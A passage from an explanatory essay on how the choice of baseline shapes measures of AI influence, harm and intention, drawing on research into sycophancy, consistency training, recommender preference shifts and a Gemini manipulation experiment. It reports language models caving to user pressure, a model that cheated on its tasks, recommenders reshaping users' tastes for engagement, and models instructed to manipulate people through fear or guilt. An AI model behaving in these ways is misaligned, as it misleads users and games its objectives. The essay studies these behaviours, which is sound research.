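| Fine-tuning to resist pressure | 1.00 | 0.01 | 125 |
| Clamp with two runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 300 |
| Trained substitute with one run | 0.73 | 0.97 | 50 |

The fine-tuned model had learned never to change its answer. A test of resistance alone would have ranked it equal to the clamp.

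The clamp's perfect score is unsurprising, because overwriting all the activity in the layers that carry the answer nearly forces the model to repeat its answer from the other run. Yang and Yeung present the score as an upper bound, which applies when somebody can write the pressure-free prompt. A clamp confined to 16 dimensions of the activity scored 0.88 and 0.90.

A better test of the baseline is to replace it with a wrong one. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, three models gave in to insistent users in 58% to 90% of cases. With the right baseline, the clamp prevented this in every case. With a baseline taken from a different question, the models resisted in only 33% to 38% of cases, about the same as after a random change of equal size. The clamp therefore works because of what the baseline contains, not merely because it disturbs those layers.

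On these ordinary questions, the clamp also raised the rate of updating, from 0.62 to 0.84 for Qwen, from 0.57 to 0.68 for Mistral and from 0.73 to 0.87 for Llama. But the researchers had to construct the evidence. About a third of the cases used a worked solution from the dataset, and the rest only cited a source for the correct answer. In the cases with worked solutions, Mistral's rate rose from 0.18 to 0.37, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

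The main weakness is that the result depends on how someone rewrites the user's prompt to remove the pressure. For example, "I'm a doctor and I'm telling you you're wrong" gives a reason to listen and applies pressure in the same sentence. The one-run substitute doesn't need a pressure-free prompt when the model is in use, but with it the model gives in to pressure about a quarter of the time. Yang and Yeung also tested only models with at most eight billion parameters.

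### Other tests that change the reference

Instead of overwriting a model's activity, one can train the model to give its pressure-free answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) ask a model plain questions and record its answers. They then train it to give the same answers when a user favours a wrong one. To test the choice of reference, they compared the model's own answers with those of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

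| Source of the reference answers | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Its own answers | 89.2% | 89.1% |

The outdated reference lowered the model's accuracy by 24 points and made it slightly more likely to agree with a user who was wrong. The damage was much smaller in the four other models, and in the smallest model the two references reduced agreement equally well.

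A model's own answers are a poor reference if they are already bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied the same kind of training to models they had first made sycophantic, or inclined to agree with users' false claims. The models' answers to plain questions were often sycophantic too, so training towards those answers increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points when it matched internal activity and by 10 points when it matched answers, though the second result varied a lot between runs. This resembles the recommender that used its own policy as the baseline and kept whichever tendency it started with.

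Africa and Mani also varied the source of the reference answers for a model that cheated on its tasks. Replacing some of the model's own answers with those of the version that had not yet learned to cheat reduced the cheating further. Answers from a much larger, more capable model worked less well than the cheating model's own, so a designer can't assume that a stronger model makes a better baseline.

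In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that the parts of a model that support deference to users also help it use new information in general. They recommend measuring both behaviours, because a method that reduces one may reduce the other.

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network face a similar choice when they replace one component's activity to find out what it does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with average activity in place of zero, because zero isn't necessarily neutral for the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that copying in activity from another run measures the component's own effect plus its interaction with the rest of the network. The same kind of interaction made the effect of the woman's exercise seem to be 3 points or 8. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal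 What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds a control for an image model by making a different change of the same size in the same place, to see how much of the effect any change of that size would have caused.

### Checks for a tester

1. Make sure the best action in the test environment changes with the delicate state. Otherwise the test says nothing about the baseline.
2. Swap the baseline. Compare the chosen one with a simpler one and with one that is deliberately wrong, such as another user's interests. If the wrong baseline does just as well, the good result doesn't come from the baseline.
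3. Run an ordinary agent and a random one alongside. The ordinary agent shows how much harm there was to prevent, and the random one shows how much occurs without any incentive.
4. Perturb the simulator that supplies the transmitted values, but leave the test world unchanged. For example, halve and double the speed at which interests change, or remove the link between interests and loyalty. Note how large an error it takes to change the agent's choices, and compare this with the simulator's errors on real records.
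5. Change the delicate state by hand partway through, as if the person had fallen into the river. Check that the agent responds as intended, and that accidents don't raise the score by which anyone selects agents.
6. Measure the delicate state itself as well as the objective. The objective is calculated with transmitted values, so it can look perfect while real users change. Record the size and direction of the change at several times, and continue until it levels off.
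7. Measure the influence that the designer wants to keep, such as loyalty won by good service or answers that improve with evidence.
8. Use the same random seeds for every baseline and report the uncertainty. With 50 cases, Yang and Yeung's resistance score of 0.73 has a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.84, which is too wide to detect small differences between baselines.

Some combinations of results point to a particular fault:

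| Result | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The state changes as much under a random agent as under the path-specific one | The state is unstable | Limit the actions themselves, for example how often the program may repeat a topic |
| The path-specific agent chooses the same harmful actions as the ordinary one under every baseline | The agent may be using a proxy | Collect data in which the proxy and the delicate state vary separately |
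| The harm disappears under one baseline and returns under another | The choice of baseline decides the result | Justify the default, or find an action that does well under both |
| The harm falls at first and then rises | The baseline may have drifted away from the real users | Reset it at each decision and run the test for longer |

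## How the baseline decides what counts as influence

After a test shows that users have changed, somebody has to decide how much of the change to attribute to the program. Suppose videos on one favourite topic make up 40% of what a user watches when she joins a video site. After five months with the site's recommender, the share is 55%. Without a recommender, it would have reached 60%, because she would have followed links from friends who share her taste. With a feed that shows the newest videos first, it would have reached 45%.

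| Baseline | Share under the baseline | Influence of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Her viewing at the start | 40% | +15 points |
| No recommender | 60% | −5 points |
| Chronological feed | 45% | +10 points |

The first row counts everything that happened to her in those months, including her friends' effect on her. The second row is useful to someone deciding whether the site should have a recommender at all, and the third to a regulator who might require a chronological feed. A critic can truthfully say the recommender narrowed her viewing by 10 points, and the company can truthfully say it broadened her viewing by 5.

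Only the 40% and the 55% are measurements. The other two shares are estimates, and a small error can change the sign of the influence. If her share without a recommender would have been 54%, the influence is +1 point instead of −5.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose making such estimates before a company deploys a new recommender:

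1. Collect records of the lists that earlier recommenders showed and the items that users chose from them.
2. Train a neural network to predict a user's preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.
3. Simulate the user under the new recommender. At each step the network predicts her preferences, the rule produces a choice, and the choice becomes part of her history.

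The researchers compare the result with "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they are willing to trust. One candidate is no change from the starting preferences. The other is the "natural shift", the change that would occur if a recommender showed random items. They would rather know how preferences develop in someone who can see and take in everything on offer. No such person exists, but random lists at least remove the recommender's control over what a user sees.

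They measure the gap between actual and safe preferences by the value of the items she chooses:

gap = Σₜ E[value of item xₜ under her actual preferences − value of xₜ under the safe preferences]

Watching a cookery video that is worth 5 to her now, but would have been worth 2 with the safe preferences, adds 3 to the gap. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of each item's value under her actual, starting and natural preferences. Unlike a path-specific agent, it can still gain by changing her tastes, because her actual preferences remain in the objective, but the other two terms reduce that gain.

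Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. These users chose more predictably if their preferences moved to certain places, so a recommender that planned ahead had a reason to move them there. The table gives the total value of the chosen items per user:

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
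| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement, by giving users tastes very different from those they would otherwise have had. Its gap is 7.6 with starting preferences as the baseline and 8.6 with natural preferences. The four recommenders rank in the same order under both baselines, so the choice of baseline didn't affect which recommender looked safest.

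The last row has a gap of −0.9 from the starting preferences. These users would have valued their items more with their original tastes than with their final tastes. Because the gap can be negative, it isn't a true distance, and a recommender could lower it by making people like its items less.

These figures rely on the true rules for how the simulated users changed. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the same long-term recommender's gap from the natural preferences came out at 3.5. The estimates still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one, but they captured less than half of the shift. With real users, nobody would have the true figure to check the estimates against.

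### Limits on influence

A penalty lets a recommender change people's preferences if the extra engagement is worth it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose fixed limits instead. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a reference policy, and call the distance between them at time t the divergence, Δ(t). The system must satisfy two conditions:

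Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is a budget for the total influence, and δ is a limit for each step.

Suppose the viewing shares in the earlier example all change in a straight line over the five months, the budget is 20 points and the limit for each month is 6:

| Baseline | Divergence in months 1 to 5 | Total | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her viewing at the start | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 45 | No |
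| No recommender | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Chronological feed | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 30 | No |

Kanwal and Tran intend the second condition to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the divergence. Measured against the chronological feed, the divergence grows by a steady 2 points a month yet exceeds the limit in month four. To control speed, a designer would have to limit how much the divergence changes from one month to the next.

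Shifts that last longer also use more of the budget. A 2-point shift in the first month that never fades uses 10 points by the fifth month, while the same shift in the fifth month uses 2. This seems reasonable, since a lasting change affects more of a person's life. The formula also has a drawback, because it compares averages. If a designer applies it to a whole population, a recommender that moves half its users 10 points one way and half 10 points the other has a divergence of zero.

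Because a distance has no sign, the limits treat broadening and narrowing alike. Persuading a gambler to bet less than he otherwise would uses up a program's budget just as fast as persuading him to bet more. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They also suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline for an educational program. A tutor changes what pupils care about, so a program that changed it in the same way would use none of its budget.

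### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that causal comparisons can't separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recipe site that changed this taste would be helping its user, but the change would count as influence against a baseline in which the dislike continues. They make this objection to both the random-list baseline and path-specific objectives.

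Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish that they didn't. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they acquired through study but resent the same taste if somebody manipulated them into it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers what to expect.

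This objection is right about approval, but it leaves open how much of a change the program caused. Suppose the user of the video site is training as a violin maker and wants most of her viewing to be about violins. She approves of the rise to 55%. Whether the recommender caused that rise still depends on the baseline, since her share of violin videos is 10 points higher than it would be with a chronological feed and 5 points lower than with no recommender. A request for consent would have the same problem, because "This list will narrow your viewing" is true compared with a chronological feed but false compared with no recommender.

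Meta-preferences may also need a baseline. Ashton and Franklin expect them to be more stable than ordinary preferences but concede that a recommender might change them in order to make other changes acceptable. A designer who worries about this has to choose between the meta-preferences the user had when she joined and those she would have now without the recommender.

### Measuring manipulation against one-sided cards

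In experiments on real people, the control group supplies the baseline. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more in one of three ways:

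- The control group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side. No AI was involved.
- A second group talked with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one side, with instructions not to deceive.
- A third group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale that the participant already favoured. They report odds ratios, in which the odds are the number of people who changed divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. The percentages below follow from the published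 counts and compare the cards with the model that had instructions to manipulate:

| Topic | Strengthened by the cards | Strengthened by the model | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Investments | 17% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. For strengthened beliefs, this ranking depends on comparing the model with the cards. The model strengthened more beliefs about health than about investments, but the health cards alone did almost as well. The ranking is more secure for people who switched sides. Switches occurred in 65% of cases for investments and 55% for health with the model, compared with 35% and 46% with the cards.

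The researchers acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference between topics. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the investment cards. The researchers also note that participants rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, which could explain the difference instead.

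The choice of control group determines which effect the study measures. If the study had compared people who talked to the model with people who read nothing, it might have found a large effect on health beliefs, because the cards the control group read were persuasive too. A comparison with people who talked to a model that only helped them decide would have shown the added effect of the hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues used such a helpful model only in conversations about public policy with simulated participants, where they counted manipulative techniques. These appeared in 1.9% of the helpful model's replies, 22.3% of replies from the model with a hidden goal, and 64.5% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate.

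One of the main findings doesn't depend on the cards, because it compares the model under two conditions. In the real conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The difference in how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them was not statistically significant, so more attempts at manipulation didn't clearly bring more success on this topic.

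### What would happen and what should happen

The one-sided cards are a descriptive baseline. They stand for what people might read if they had no AI to talk to, and nobody claims that people ought to read them. Using a human tutor as the baseline is normative, because tutors are chosen partly because people approve of what they do.

Research on side effects mostly uses descriptive baselines, to filter out whatever the agent didn't cause. Suppose a patient dies of a heart attack while a hospital robot stands idle in the corridor. Under a descriptive baseline, the death isn't part of the robot's impact, because it would have happened even if the hospital had never bought the robot. To say that the robot killed the patient by doing nothing adds a judgement about responsibility. With a descriptive baseline, the designer also doesn't have to write down what ought to happen in every new environment.

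Opponents of the inaction baseline reply that some defaults are bad and an agent should depart from them. If the hospital bought the robot to bring defibrillators to patients, standing idle is a failure, and the natural comparison is with a robot that does its job. An agent that sticks to a bad default can leave people in danger, as the agent in the water vat example did when it left a person trapped. One compromise is to compare the agent with a simple policy of normal conduct, such as driving carefully in one's lane, instead of with inaction.

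Both sides can be right about the robot, because they are answering different questions. The robot made no difference compared with its absence, but someone died who would have lived if it had done its duty. Using one figure to answer both questions causes confusion. A tutoring program that matches its tutor baseline has a measured influence of zero, but it may have changed its pupils a great deal. A descriptive baseline, such as the same children without any tuition, would show how much the program changes them, while the tutor baseline shows whether it goes further than a teacher should.

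A normative baseline for a delicate state also requires the designer to say what a person's preferences ought to be, which is the judgement that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

### Intention relative to the alternatives

People who object to an influence often want to know whether it was intended. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention by comparing an action with a reference set of alternatives. They hold some outcomes at the values the chosen action gives them and check whether an alternative would then be at least as good for the agent. By their definition, the agent intended to affect the smallest set of outcomes for which this is true. In the notation of natural effects, the alternative's value to the agent is U(a′, O(a)), where a is the chosen action, a′ the alternative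 and O the fixed outcomes.

In one of their examples, a man takes the first of two jobs:

| | Money | Girlfriend impressed | Parents pleased | Cost of working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 5 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 7 |
| Second job | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| No job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the only alternative is no job, not working would be worth 5 if he had the money anyway and 3 if his girlfriend were impressed anyway, both less than 7. With both guaranteed, it would be worth 8, which is more than 7, so he intended both. When the only alternative is the second job, perhaps because everybody expected him to accept it, that job would be worth 6 + 3 = 9 if his girlfriend were impressed anyway, so he intended only to impress her. The money no longer counts as intended because he would have earned it in either job.

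Adding a morally better option to the reference set can also reveal an intention. In another example, a man can save George, or save Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of a rescue. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intended only to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he also intended to protect his shoes, because he would have saved Tom and Jim if the shoes had been safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which alternatives belong in the set.

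In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this definition so that an agent can intend an outcome in some circumstances but not others. They apply it to a recommender whose users are equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. Users watch any video that matches their preference or is addictive. The recommender earns 1 if the user watches, and it always shows addictive videos. Ward and colleagues conclude that the recommender intends users to watch, because if they were going to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good.

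The reference set affects this verdict too. If the only alternative is to show everyone comedy, comedy fans would watch either way, so the recommender intends only to make drama fans watch. If the only alternative is to match each user's preference, everyone would watch either way, so the recommender does not intend to make anyone watch, even though it chose to hook people when it could have served them equally well. An investigator who left the comedy policy out of the set would miss the intention to make drama fans watch.

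Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that needs no reference set. The investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, GPT-4 urged a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help instead of treating himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin. By this test, the change in advice shows that GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance.

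The test can give the wrong answer if the added sentence also changes something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user said he already knew how to make it. The model probably refused because the extra sentence revealed what the text was about, but a naive application of the test would imply that it had intended to teach him.

### Harm relative to a default

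An influence may be intended and still do no harm. Under the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a measure by comparing the action a with a default action a₀:

expected harm of a = E[max(0, U(a₀) − U(a))]

Here U(a) measures how well off the person is after action a, and both terms use the same background factors. The maximum keeps benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others.

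Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive. Richens and colleagues use leaving patients untreated as the default. Against that default, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second harms the patients it kills who would otherwise have lived, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total. They report that doctors favour the first treatment for this reason.

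The verdict is reversed if the second treatment is the default, perhaps because it has become standard practice. Assume that the patients whom one treatment saves are no more or less likely than others to be saved by the other. The first treatment then fails 20% of patients, and the second would have saved 80% of those, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The second treatment can't do harm compared with itself:

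| Default | Harm of the first treatment | Harm of the second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.10 |
| First treatment | 0 | 0.16 |
| Second treatment | 0.16 | 0 |

The default also changes what a cautious agent does. Richens and colleagues let an agent subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. With λ = 1 and no treatment as the default, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent prescribes the first. With the second treatment as the default, the first scores 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64 and the second scores 0.8. The agent then prescribes the second, which kills one patient in five, even though the drugs and patients are the same.

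Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a doctor for negligence. In this case, the two defaults could give different results. A doctor who prescribed the first treatment after the second had become standard would leave no patient worse off than without treatment, but would still cause harm compared with standard practice.

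*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worth less to them than this default. One reason for the change is the case of a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp rebels were about to destroy. Compared with doing nothing, the drone made the refugees no worse off, since they would have died anyway. Most people would still say it harmed them. The definition gives this answer because the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked, and compare the deaths with a default in which the refugees live.

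The default utility makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Suppose a program that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour, and she dies. Her family and the hospital may agree that a human would probably have found the tumour. The family takes her survival as the default and concludes that the program harmed her. The hospital argues that using the program was the best policy and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy, so it concludes that the program did not harm her.

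A driving case from the same paper involves both a dispute about the default and one about the facts. A self-driving car comes upon a stationary vehicle that it will hit in 8 seconds. Bob, the driver, would need up to 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence, which injures him much less severely than a collision would have. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 to Bob if he is unhurt, 6 if he hits the fence and 1 if he hits the vehicle. The car didn't harm him if the default is 1, but it may have if the default is 10. Bob also claims that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Engineers can examine that claim, but they can't settle the default by measurement, because it depends on whether he was entitled to arrive unhurt.

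Beckers and colleagues regard this room for disagreement as a strength of their definition. It becomes a weakness if the parties choose their defaults after the accident, when the manufacturer will prefer 1 and Bob will prefer 10. The parties should agree on a default before the car goes on the road, as with the safe defaults in Chen's insurance scheme.
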